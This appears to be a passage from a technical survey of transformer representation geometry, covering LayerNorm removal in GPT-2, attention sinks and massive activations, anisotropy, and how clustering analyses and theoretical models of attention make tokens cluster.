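Baroni and colleagues compared the results with the original models and with controls that were fine-tuned the same way but kept their normalisation. The table gives next-token loss on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They filtered out sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters.

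| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without LayerNorm | Increase over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

Some of the increase in loss comes from the fine-tuning itself. The two larger models' loss was less than 0.02 higher than that of the controls. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap, so normalisation seems to give a small but lasting benefit. For a sense of scale, Heimersheim estimated that a loss difference of 0.05 in GPT-2 Small is like having 93 million parameters instead of 117 million.

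On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Its median loss was only 1.09, and about 99.9% of tokens had losses below 49, so the rest must have averaged more than 100,000. The final LayerNorm probably prevents such extremes in the original by giving the last vector a nearly fixed length, which limits how high any token's score can be. Without that limit, an unusual character that produces a very long vector can make the model assign a wrong token a probability extremely close to 1.

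### What the divisor does inside GPT-2

Direct logit attribution estimates how much one component, such as an attention head, contributes to a token's final score. It takes the vector c that the head added to the stream, divides it by the length of the final vector, and computes the dot product with the token's output vector. To get the true direct effect, one removes c, which also changes the final vector's length, and recomputes the score.

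Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), of which one head contributed (0, 4), and the token's output vector is (1, 0). The head added nothing in the token's direction, so the method gives it a contribution of 0. But the token's score is 3/3 = 1.00 without the head and 3/5 = 0.60 with it. The head lowers the score by 0.40 because it increases the length that the vector is divided by from 3 to 5.

Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences. In the original model, the method's average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). It was 58% in the fine-tuned control and exactly 0% in the model without LayerNorm. This is better evidence for the shared divisor than the addition models give, because it comes from an ordinary language model on ordinary text, without artificial noise. However,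 it covers only the final normalisation.

Some neurons in GPT-2, called confidence neurons, affect its output mainly through this divisor. They have large weights but shift the scores of all tokens about equally, which on its own barely changes the probabilities. However, they also change the length of the final vector, and therefore the divisor. If the best candidate scores 3 points more than its only rival, its probability is 95%. If a neuron then doubles the vector's length by adding a component at right angles to both candidates' output vectors, the gap shrinks to 1.5 points and the probability falls to 82%.

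Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. The loss rose in the original model, rose less in the fine-tuned control and didn't change at all in the model without LayerNorm. That model was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, was 2.53 instead of 2.86. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the inactive neurons explain only part of this. This implies that if a centroid averages away a part of the vector that seems irrelevant to every token's score, the model's certainty can still change.

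Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate on 480 prompts that required choosing between two names. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying a vector from one prompt into another. Researchers had partly blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, because the gradient through a normalisation step is zero along the vector's own direction. Other nonlinear steps in the model probably cause these errors.

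### The long vector at the first position

In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows from a length of about 500 to about 3,600, mostly in the attention sublayer of one early layer. Normalisation makes such vectors nearly identical. Suppose two of them share a part of length 3,600 and each also has its own part of length 500, with all three parts at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.98, and after normalisation each vector's own part is only about 14% as long as the whole vector. Such vectors form a real, tight cluster, and its centroid would be a reasonable substitute for its members. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the same effect in models with pre-norm RMSNorm. Tokens with extreme values become nearly constant vectors after normalisation, which gives attention heads a stable target for a sink.

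In the model without LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector stayed between 300 and 500 at all layers, much like that of other tokens' vectors. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%, so sinks became less common but did not disappear. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* likewise found that sinks could persist when training suppressed the extreme values. It concludes that sinks and extreme values usually occur together because of the architecture, not because one depends on the other.

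The change in the first token's length complicates the case against LayerNorm. A constant divisor works as well as a separate one for each token if all the tokens have similar lengths, and Baroni and colleagues' penalty pushed the models towards similar lengths. They report that lengths also evened out without the penalty. The fine-tuned models may therefore have learned to keep their vectors near a sphere without LayerNorm. If so, the experiment shows that GPT-2 can do without the normalisation step, but doesn't show whether it can do without vectors of similar length.

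### Finding syntax on and off the sphere

Another way to see how much the division matters is to leave the model alone and compare its raw and normalised vectors. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, did this for grammar. In a syntactic tree, each word is linked to the word it depends on, so "superb" and "film" are a certain number of links apart. A structural probe is a matrix B trained so that

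$$\lVert B(x_i - x_j) \rVert^2$$

is close to the number of links between words i and j. From these distances one can rebuild a tree and count how many of the true links it contains.

Most of LayerNorm makes no difference to such a probe. The shift β cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other, and B can absorb the scale γ and the subtraction of the mean. No single matrix can reproduce the division by each token's own standard deviation, so the comparison isolates that division, which is also what Baroni and colleagues removed.

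For the smallest GPT-2, the best probe on the raw stream recovered 77.6% of the links, and the best one on the normalised stream recovered 77.4%. Across all layers, probes on the normalised stream were worse by half a percentage point on average. The difference exceeded 1.5 points only in the deepest layers, where the raw vectors become much longer.

So the division adds or removes little information about syntax. This is consistent with Heimersheim's observation that the standard deviation varies little between tokens in GPT-2, apart from the first token and the end-of-text marker. When the divisor is nearly constant, raw and normalised distances within a sentence are almost proportional. But Vigneaux and colleagues trained a new probe for each kind of vector, and each probe kept only 64 of the 768 dimensions, so we can't infer from their result whether a token has the same nearest neighbours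 in both versions, or falls into the same clusters.

### Training without normalisation

Baroni and colleagues started from models that had learned with LayerNorm, so their work leaves open whether a model could learn without it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, trained models from scratch with a substitute called Dynamic Tanh:

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

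Tanh acts on each entry separately. It is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, and a single learned number, α, sets how soon it levels off.

The idea came from plotting LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in models for images and speech. For any one token the points form a straight line, since LayerNorm multiplies all of that token's entries by the same factor. The line is steeper for tokens with smaller entries, and together the lines form an S-shaped curve that resembles tanh. About 99% of the values lie in the nearly straight middle of the curve. Zhu and colleagues suspect that normalisation is useful mainly because it compresses the extreme values in the remaining 1%.

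LLaMA models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters were trained on 200 billion tokens each, with either Dynamic Tanh or RMSNorm. At every size, the final training loss with Dynamic Tanh was within 0.01 of the loss with RMSNorm, and the average scores on 15 tasks were the same.

Dynamic Tanh transforms each entry separately, so it has no shared divisor and doesn't put vectors on a sphere. With α = 0.5, an entry of 1 becomes 0.46 and an entry of 2 becomes 0.76, so V and 2V remain distinct. Features can still affect each other, because most are spread over many entries and several together can push an entry into the range where tanh levels off. If the results at 70 billion parameters hold up, a transformer of that size does not need a shared divisor to predict text well.

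Other work is less favourable to Dynamic Tanh. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) tested it in a model with 64 million parameters. With only a million training tokens, the LayerNorm model memorised the data, and Dynamic Tanh had the lower loss on new text (6.82 compared with 9.38). With 118 million tokens, its loss was clearly higher (4.31 compared with 3.63). The setting of α may account for some of the disagreement, since Zhu and colleagues had to adjust its starting value for language models. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) argues that Dynamic Tanh doesn't control how the variance of the stream grows with depth, so nothing guarantees stable training at scale. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that a related function, Derf, did better than both Dynamic Tanh and the standard methods, but the fields it lists are images, speech and DNA, not text.

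The choice of normalisation can matter more during training than these comparisons suggest. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) examined 48-layer post-norm training runs in which all the tokens of a sequence became nearly identical. It attributes the runs' failure to recover partly to RMSNorm, which shrinks the gradients reaching the earlier layers.

### Clusters with and without normalisation

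These experiments measured loss, attribution, vector length, attention and syntax, but not whether representations cluster. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) shows that the placement of normalisation affects how tokens cluster in a simplified theoretical model. No study seems to have measured clustering in matched trained models with and without normalisation.

*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) comes closest to such a comparison. It followed the tokens of a text through a 24-layer model. In a simplified version of the model, the tokens formed groups of vectors pointing in similar directions. Similar groups persisted in the deeper layers of the full version, which had both LayerNorm and MLPs. When the study removed both from GPT-2, the vectors' lengths grew without limit.

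This suggests that tokens can group by direction with or without normalisation, at least within one text. But the two versions differ in their MLPs as well as in LayerNorm, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. The evidence is also visual, based on two-dimensional projections, and the 24-layer model's attention matrices were constrained to fit the study's theory.

Baroni and colleagues have released their models without LayerNorm, which makes a better test possible. A researcher could collect the vectors for "bank" from one of these models and from its fine-tuned control, cluster both sets, and compare how much the output changes when each vector is replaced with its cluster's centroid. The penalty on differences in length would still complicate the result, because it gives the model without LayerNorm some of the geometry that the test is meant to remove.

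## Why distances between representations can mislead

Clustering algorithms group vectors by distance alone. In a transformer, that distance can depend mostly on a vector that nearly every token shares, or on a few coordinates that have little to do with meaning.

### An offset that every token shares

Take two vectors a and b of length 1 at right angles, so that their cosine similarity is 0. Now add to both the same vector c, which has length 4 and is at right angles to each of them:

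$$\cos(a + c,\; b + c) = \frac{c \cdot c}{\lVert a + c \rVert \, \lVert b + c \rVert} = \frac{16}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{17}} = \frac{16}{17} \approx 0.94$$

The two tokens still share nothing except c, but their cosine similarity makes them look like near-synonyms. Subtracting c brings the similarity back to 0.

In a real model c is unknown, so researchers estimate it by averaging the vectors of many tokens, then subtract that average from each vector. This is called centring. The sample has to be large enough for the tokens' individual parts to cancel. With only two tokens, a + c and b + c, the average is c + (a + b)/2, and subtracting it would leave two vectors with a similarity of −1. LayerNorm doesn't centre vectors in this way, because it subtracts the average of each vector's own entries rather than each coordinate's average across tokens.

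Adding the offset c does not change the Euclidean distance between the vectors, which stays at √2 (about 1.41), so k-means on the raw vectors finds the same clusters. But if a researcher first scales every vector to length 1, the distance between the offset vectors shrinks to 0.34. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) also points out that the centroids k-means returns all contain the offset, so they look alike when compared by cosine similarity.

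Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's representations to point in similar directions, whatever they encode. Ethayarajh (2019) measured it as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words and found it in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older non-transformer model. The architecture alone doesn't determine how strong anisotropy is. *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) examined CLIP, which learned to match captions with images and processes the captions with an adapted GPT-2 architecture. CLIP's average similarity was below 0.25 in all layers, while GPT-2's can approach 0.9.

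### How large the offset is

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed a centroid for each vocabulary item and then averaged the centroids. With depth, this average became about 11 times as long in GPT-2 (rising from 35 to 379) and about 17 times as long in Gemma-2 (from 25 to 424). The typical distance from an item's centroid to the average was about 0.8 times the average's length in GPT-2's early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times at the last layer. If two items differ from the average in unrelated directions, these ratios correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.61 and 0.92 between their centroids. In Gemma-2's deeper layers, the ratio was 0.6 to 0.7, which gives a similarity of about 0.7.

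Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, followed the offset through the training of Qwen3-0.6B. They divided the length of the mean vector μ by the root mean square length of all l vectors:

$$R = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{l}\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2}}$$

If all the vectors have the same length, R² is their average cosine similarity. R generally rose during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Late in training, nearly every token entering the deepest layer's MLP had a positive cosine similarity with the mean. The mean had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the direction that accounts for most of the vectors' total squared length. Tokens had both positive and negative values along the next such direction.

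Representations can share a dominant mean direction and still form clusters. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) found that, across models and domains, human-written and machine-written texts each formed a single peak around their own mean direction. But the peak appears in a plot of each vector's similarity to the mean, which can hide groups that differ in other directions. In the example above, a tight group around a + c and another around b + c would both have a similarity of 0.97 to c, so they would form one peak.

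The information that distinguishes tokens may lie mostly at right angles to the mean activation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the angle between the mean activation and the directions learned by several families of sparse autoencoders, and found medians between 88 and 94 degrees. They consider this separation necessary for the autoencoders to work. However, two random directions in 768 dimensions typically form an angle within about two degrees of 90, so most of these medians are close to what chance would give.

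### When a few coordinates decide the distance

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) used this to find which coordinates make random tokens look alike. They sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and tested four transformers with 768 coordinates each. They then removed the coordinates that contributed most and measured how much of the variance in the original similarities the remaining coordinates could explain. For comparison, they also tested Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

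| Model | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variance explained without it | Variance explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |

In BERT, then, a single coordinate out of 768 largely determined which pairs of tokens counted as similar.

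A coordinate with a large but constant value raises all similarities by about the same amount, so it hardly changes which tokens are nearest neighbours, and it cancels out of Euclidean distance. A coordinate that varies a lot is more harmful. If one coordinate had a standard deviation of 50 and the other 767 each had a standard deviation of 0.77 (roughly the spread of ordinary coordinates in XLNet's last layer), the first would account for 85% of the average squared distance between tokens, and k-means would divide the data mainly along it.

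Timkey and van Schijndel found that these "rogue dimensions" took unusual values mostly at full stops and at the first position in a text. So a clustering algorithm might put full stops in one cluster and most words in another, even if the other 767 coordinates separated those words by meaning.

They also set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured the change in the model's predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity made almost no difference. This mismatch between the effect on similarity and the effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. However, *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that outlier coordinates in the last layer can help a model predict frequent tokens.

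### Massive activations

Massive activations are a more extreme case. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as a few coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at one token position and nearly the same for every input. They usually occur at the first token and make its vector very long.

Such a token can distort an analysis of all the others. If one token in a thousand has a value of 10,000 in some coordinate and the rest average zero, the mean in that coordinate is 10. Subtracting the mean would shift the 999 ordinary tokens by −10. K-means may also place a centroid at the long vector, because it minimises squared distances. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) links massive activations to the low entropy that Skean and colleagues measured in the middle layers, which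 supports the idea that one very long vector causes part of the drop in entropy.

Removing these values from the model itself, rather than only from an analysis, can lower the model's quality, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* notes. The sources agree that the values act as fixed biases inside attention, and a constant value can matter to the computation without helping to tell one token from another. That loss of quality need not contradict Timkey and van Schijndel, who tested only the last four layers, where few attention steps remain.

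### Where the large values come from

According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), unusually large weights in the second matrix of an MLP amplify particular coordinates of certain tokens. The resulting massive outliers affect those tokens' queries and keys, and attention heads then use the tokens as sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that these outliers emerge at one identifiable layer, after which the token's vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers.

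Researchers still dispute this chain. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) argues that explanations based on amplification by early MLPs are only partial. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether the outliers arise because the residual stream serves too many functions. It gave models with 160 million and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The same kind of outlier formed inside that channel, which the paper takes as a sign that outliers serve a function.

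None of this explains why the large values fall on single coordinates. Most components read from the residual stream and write to it through learned matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix to match would give the same model in different coordinates. A large feature in an arbitrary direction should therefore spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each.

A common guess is that LayerNorm causes outlier coordinates, because its learned scale treats each coordinate individually. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. To measure how closely the vectors aligned with the coordinates, they computed the kurtosis of each vector's entries, which is higher when there are more extreme values. It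 should be about 3 if features point in random directions, but the model's values were far higher.

They then ran three tests:

1. They trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that had one learned scale for the whole vector, so that normalisation no longer favoured any coordinate. The outliers were just as extreme, or slightly more so.
2. They rotated the residual stream of this trained model and adjusted its matrices to match. If the model relied on rounding errors that depend on the coordinates, its loss should have risen noticeably. It barely changed.
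3. They trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the sublayers. These models performed as well as the original. With one shared rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates that the sublayers used. With a different rotation for every read and write, they almost vanished everywhere.

The remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser that updates the weights in most language models. Adam scales each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues tentatively identified Adam as the cause but allowed for another, unidentified mechanism. Later evidence also points to Adam. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters that Park and colleagues trained with a different optimiser and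 that did not develop the usual outliers.

The experiment ruled out LayerNorm as the reason large values align with coordinates. But LayerNorm may still help make those values large, since every model in the experiment still divided vectors by their length.

Rotating all the vectors can hide an outlier coordinate without changing the cosine similarities or Euclidean distances used for clustering. Suppose all tokens share a value of 100 in one of 10,000 coordinates. A rotation could spread this shared component evenly, so that it contributes 1 to every coordinate. No coordinate would then stand out, but the shared component would still have length 100 and would inflate cosine similarity just as much. A model without outlier coordinates can therefore still be anisotropic.

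### How training can create an offset

Adam may also contribute to the offset itself, at least in the vectors that a model uses to score the next token. For a final vector h, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output vector $w_j$ of vocabulary item j is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = (p_j - y_j)\, h$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of item j, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct item and 0 for all others. Training thus pushes every incorrect item in the same direction, away from h. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, argued that over many steps this makes the embeddings drift together.

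But the factors $p_j - y_j$ add up to zero, so under plain gradient descent the push on the correct item balances the smaller pushes on the rest, and the average output vector doesn't move. Adam scales these pushes differently for different items, which can break the balance. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) credits Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) with tracing the common shift to this scaling. In GPT-2 the output vectors are also the input embeddings, so each token's residual stream starts with the shift included.

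Cao and colleagues showed that later layers add to the mean. In Qwen3-0.6B, attention and the MLPs both strengthened it early in training, and the MLPs did most of the strengthening later. The mean also became the main source of extreme values. Among the largest 0.1% of entries in deep layers, its median share of the squared value rose from almost nothing to about 95%.

### Can vectors be both evenly spread and clustered?

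If anisotropy distorts distances, one might want a model whose vectors spread evenly in all directions. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that such a model could not have clear clusters. They measured even spread, or isotropy, with IsoScore, which is highest when the variance is equal in every direction. For clusters they used the silhouette score. For each vector, let A be the average distance to the rest of its own group and B the average distance to the nearest other group:

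$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{B - A}{\max(A, B)}$$

The score is close to 1 when groups are tight and well separated. Raising it means shrinking the distances within groups, but they say isotropy requires all distances to be large.

To test this, they adjusted sentence and word vectors directly so that a linear classifier could label them more accurately. One task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Over 1,000 updates, the silhouette scores rose and the IsoScores fell. The correlation between the two was −0.81 for the film reviews and ranged from −0.88 to −0.98 for the other three tasks.

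Isotropy and tight clustering conflict when there are few groups, but not in general. Four tight groups centred at (10, 0), (0, 10), (−10, 0) and (0, −10) are clearly separate and have the same variance in both dimensions, so both scores are close to their maximum. The proof misses this case because it treats isotropy as making distances large, whereas IsoScore depends only on whether the variances are equal. Very tight groups can fill d dimensions evenly only if there are at least d + 1 of them. The film-review vectors had 384 dimensions and only two labels, so pulling each label's vectors together was bound to concentrate the variance. The same limit would not apply to a language model with thousands of clusters.

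Representations can also be anisotropic without forming clusters. For example, a single round cloud of points far from the origin has a high average cosine similarity but no separate groups.

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds in models such as BERT, but also argued that these spaces are isotropic when viewed differently. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models*, summarise the finding as local isotropy, meaning that vectors can spread evenly within a neighbourhood even if the whole set does not. This is compatible with Mickus and Attieh's result, which concerns the whole set.

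Subtracting the mean centres a set of vectors on the origin but doesn't change its shape, so it doesn't make the vectors more evenly spread. The four film phrases from earlier, at (±10, ±1), already have a mean of zero, yet 99% of their variance lies in one dimension. *IsoScore* (2021) criticises the claim that subtracting the mean restores isotropy, or even spread, because the measurements behind that claim used a score that is close to 1 for any data with a mean of zero.

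### What a clustering study should report

The choice between cosine similarity and Euclidean distance matters less where vectors have similar lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the last token's vector in Llama 3.1 8B. From the fourth layer on, the standard deviation of its length was only 2% to 8% of the mean, so the two measures should give similar neighbours. Pooling all positions is riskier because it can mix attention sinks with ordinary tokens, which *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found greatly increased the variation in length. In its tests, classifiers could identify concepts from a vector's direction almost as well as from the full vector, but were close to chance when given only its length. That favours cosine similarity for clustering by meaning, provided that the clustering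 study deals with the offset.

Researchers should report whether they centred the vectors and which tokens they used to compute the mean. When Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosine similarities with human ratings of word similarity, subtracting the mean improved agreement in most models. It didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions still varied too much. Centring can also remove useful information. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's vectors for 169 demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.30, but lowered it within each of the three types of group.

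Outlier coordinates need separate treatment. Timkey and van Schijndel got the best results from standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The last layers then agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle layers did, so the distance measure largely caused the apparent loss of meaning in late layers. *Ablating Archetypes* objects that standardisation gives special status to coordinates that are otherwise arbitrary. Standardisation works best when the outliers lie on single coordinates, and could miss a large direction spread over many. Repeating the clustering with and without the outlier coordinates, and without sink tokens, would show whether the result depends on them.

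Studies that average token vectors should also check text length. Suppose each token is a shared offset of length 1 plus an unrelated part of length 1. Averaging n tokens preserves the offset but shrinks the rest to 1/√n, so two unrelated texts of n tokens each have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/n}$$

That is 0.50 for single tokens, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) warns that this effect can dominate comparisons between languages, because the same sentence may have more tokens in one language than in another.

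Any threshold for calling vectors "similar" should be based on the model's own vectors. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looked for layers whose contributions oppose those of the previous layer, and counted a cosine similarity below −0.1 as opposition. For contributions to different tokens, the similarity had a standard deviation of 0.033, so the threshold was about three standard deviations from the average. For random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation would be only 0.016, which would make the same threshold look twice as strict.

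A study should repeat the clustering on artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones but no groups, and on vectors from a copy of the model with random weights. Even an untrained transformer starts every occurrence of "bank" from the same embedding, so its vectors may cluster by word. A cluster is evidence of something the model learned only if it is absent from the random copy or clearly weaker there.

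## Why attention in theory pulls tokens into clusters, and what trained models do

Attention itself may also make an untrained transformer's vectors cluster. In simplified mathematical models, attention pulls the tokens of a prompt towards each other whatever the text means, and with enough layers it merges them all. If trained models behaved the same way, their representations would reduce to clusters, at least within a single prompt.

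### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, treat each token's vector as a particle moving across a sphere, with the model's layers as time. Layers can be treated this way because residual connections turn a pass through a deep model into a path of many short steps. Layer normalisation keeps the particles on the sphere.

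They simplify the rest heavily. Their main model has one attention head per layer, no MLPs and no mask, and the query, key and value matrices are all the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If $x_i$ is the vector of token i, with length 1, its velocity is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j\Big), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_k}}$$

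The weights $w_{ij}$ are ordinary attention weights. The sum is the attention output, and $P_i$ removes the part along $x_i$ so that the particle stays on the surface. The number β sets how sharply attention concentrates on the highest scores. In a real head, it depends on the size of the query and key matrices.

With identity matrices, the score between two tokens is β times their cosine similarity, so each token gives the most weight to the tokens closest to it. The head copies those tokens' vectors unchanged, which moves each token towards them. Tokens therefore attract each other, more strongly the closer they are.

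The sphere is a fair approximation for at least one trained model. In ALBERT XLarge, the entries of the learned scale γ average 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.008, so γ scales all coordinates almost equally and the shape stays nearly spherical. The assumption of identity matrices is much less realistic.

### The two-token case

With two tokens, the attraction has a simple formula. Let φ be the angle between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let w be the weight that each gives the other. The attention output at token 1 is $(1-w)x_1 + w x_2$. $P_1$ removes all of the first term and leaves only the part of $x_2$ that is perpendicular to $x_1$, which has length sin φ. Token 1 therefore turns towards token 2 at rate w sin φ. Token 2 does the same in the other direction, so

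$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -2w \sin\varphi, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(1 - \cos\varphi)}}$$

The angle always shrinks, unless the tokens start at exactly opposite points. How fast it shrinks depends on β:

| Sharpness β | Weight w at 90° | Rate at 90° (radians per unit of time) | Time to go from 90° to 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.013 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000091 | about 1,100 |

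One unit of time corresponds very roughly to one layer. At β = 1, two unrelated tokens come together within a few layers, while at β = 10 they would still be far apart after the last layer of any existing model.

Sharp attention slows distant tokens much more than near ones. At β = 5, two tokens 30 degrees apart approach each other at a rate of 0.34, about 25 times as fast as two tokens at right angles. Tokens that start fairly close therefore merge quickly into groups, which then barely move. The formula for two tokens also applies to two tight groups of equal size, because the group size cancels out of w.

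Larger groups attract more strongly. At β = 5, a token gives 0.7% of its attention weight to a single other token at right angles to it. If a tight group of 100 tokens lies in that direction instead, the group gets $100/(e^5 + 100)$, or 40%. Large clusters can therefore absorb stray tokens long before two clusters of equal size would merge.

### One cluster in the end, several for a long time

*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) surveys what mathematicians have proved about this model. The central theorem is that all tokens eventually converge to a single point. It holds for two or more tokens in at least three dimensions, at any β ≥ 0 and from almost every starting position, but only for identity matrices or closely related matrices.

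The proof uses a quantity called the interaction energy, which is proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}$$

This sum is larger when tokens are closer together. In the model it never falls as the tokens move, so they must settle where it stops rising. Several arrangements meet that condition, such as two clusters at opposite points, but only the single cluster is stable. In any other arrangement, a slight displacement starts the tokens moving again.

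Tokens converge exponentially fast if they all start in the same half of the sphere, as randomly placed tokens do whenever there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. However, the exponential rate applies only to the final approach, and tokens can take a very long time to reach that stage, as the two-token table shows for β = 10.

During that wait the tokens can form metastable clusters. Rigollet describes tokens that start in several well-separated groups. Each group contracts to a tight cluster in a time proportional to β. The clusters then persist for a time that grows exponentially with β. Eventually they merge one pair at a time, starting with the closest. The energy rises in steps, with a long flat stretch between mergers.

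The number of initial clusters is known only in simple cases. For tokens scattered at random along a line, the expected number grows slightly faster than the square root of β, so quadrupling β, which sets how sharp attention is, would roughly double the number of clusters.

Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet found similar behaviour without a sphere in *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (ICML 2026). They started with infinitely sharp attention (infinite β), where each token moves only towards the token with the highest score. Under mild conditions, the outermost tokens then stay where they are, and every other token moves in a straight line to one of them, which acts as a cluster centre. For finite β, they analysed a random version of attention in which each token moves towards one token, chosen with probability equal to its attention weight. Tokens get close to the outermost positions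 within a fixed number of steps, remain there for a time exponential in β, and finally collapse to one point.

Clustering requires attention scores that favour similar tokens. If the query and key matrices instead make tokens give most weight to dissimilar ones, even infinitely sharp attention can bring all the tokens to a single point at the centre.

### How the placement of normalisation changes the speed

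The sphere corresponds to post-norm. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream vector can grow longer, so the same attention output changes its direction less. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* describes six normalisation schemes with one equation for the tokens' directions, in which the schemes differ only in a factor that divides each token's speed. This factor is 1 for post-norm and the length of the token's vector for pre-norm.

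When two tokens have almost merged, each gives the other an attention weight of about 1/2. Under post-norm, the angle φ between them then shrinks at a rate of φ, so it decays like $e^{-t}$. Under pre-norm, each attention output has a length of nearly 1 and points almost along the residual stream, so the stream's length grows roughly like t. The angle then shrinks at a rate of only φ/t, so it decays like 1/t. Between times 10 and 40, the angle would fall to a quarter of its initial value under pre-norm, but to about a ten-trillionth under post-norm.

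All six schemes still end with one cluster. For pre-norm, the theorem doesn't rule out an exception where some token's length almost stops growing at times. This exception can't occur with fewer than $e^\beta$ tokens, which at β = 5 means at most 148. The placement of normalisation can also change the tokens' paths, so the single cluster may form at a different point.

Tokens approach clusters more slowly under pre-norm, which according to Rigollet fits the experience that pre-norm models make better use of their depth in practice. Cosine similarities in transformers with random weights also followed the predicted curves closely. GPT-2 and most current models are pre-norm, so the theory itself predicts much weaker clustering in them than the original model on the sphere suggests.

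### What residual connections prevent

An earlier paper, *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021), showed that stacks of attention layers without residual connections or MLPs undergo rank collapse, in which all the tokens of a prompt end up with nearly the same vector. The paper concluded that residual connections play a crucial part in preventing this. That seems to conflict with the particle model, whose tokens merge even though it includes residual connections.

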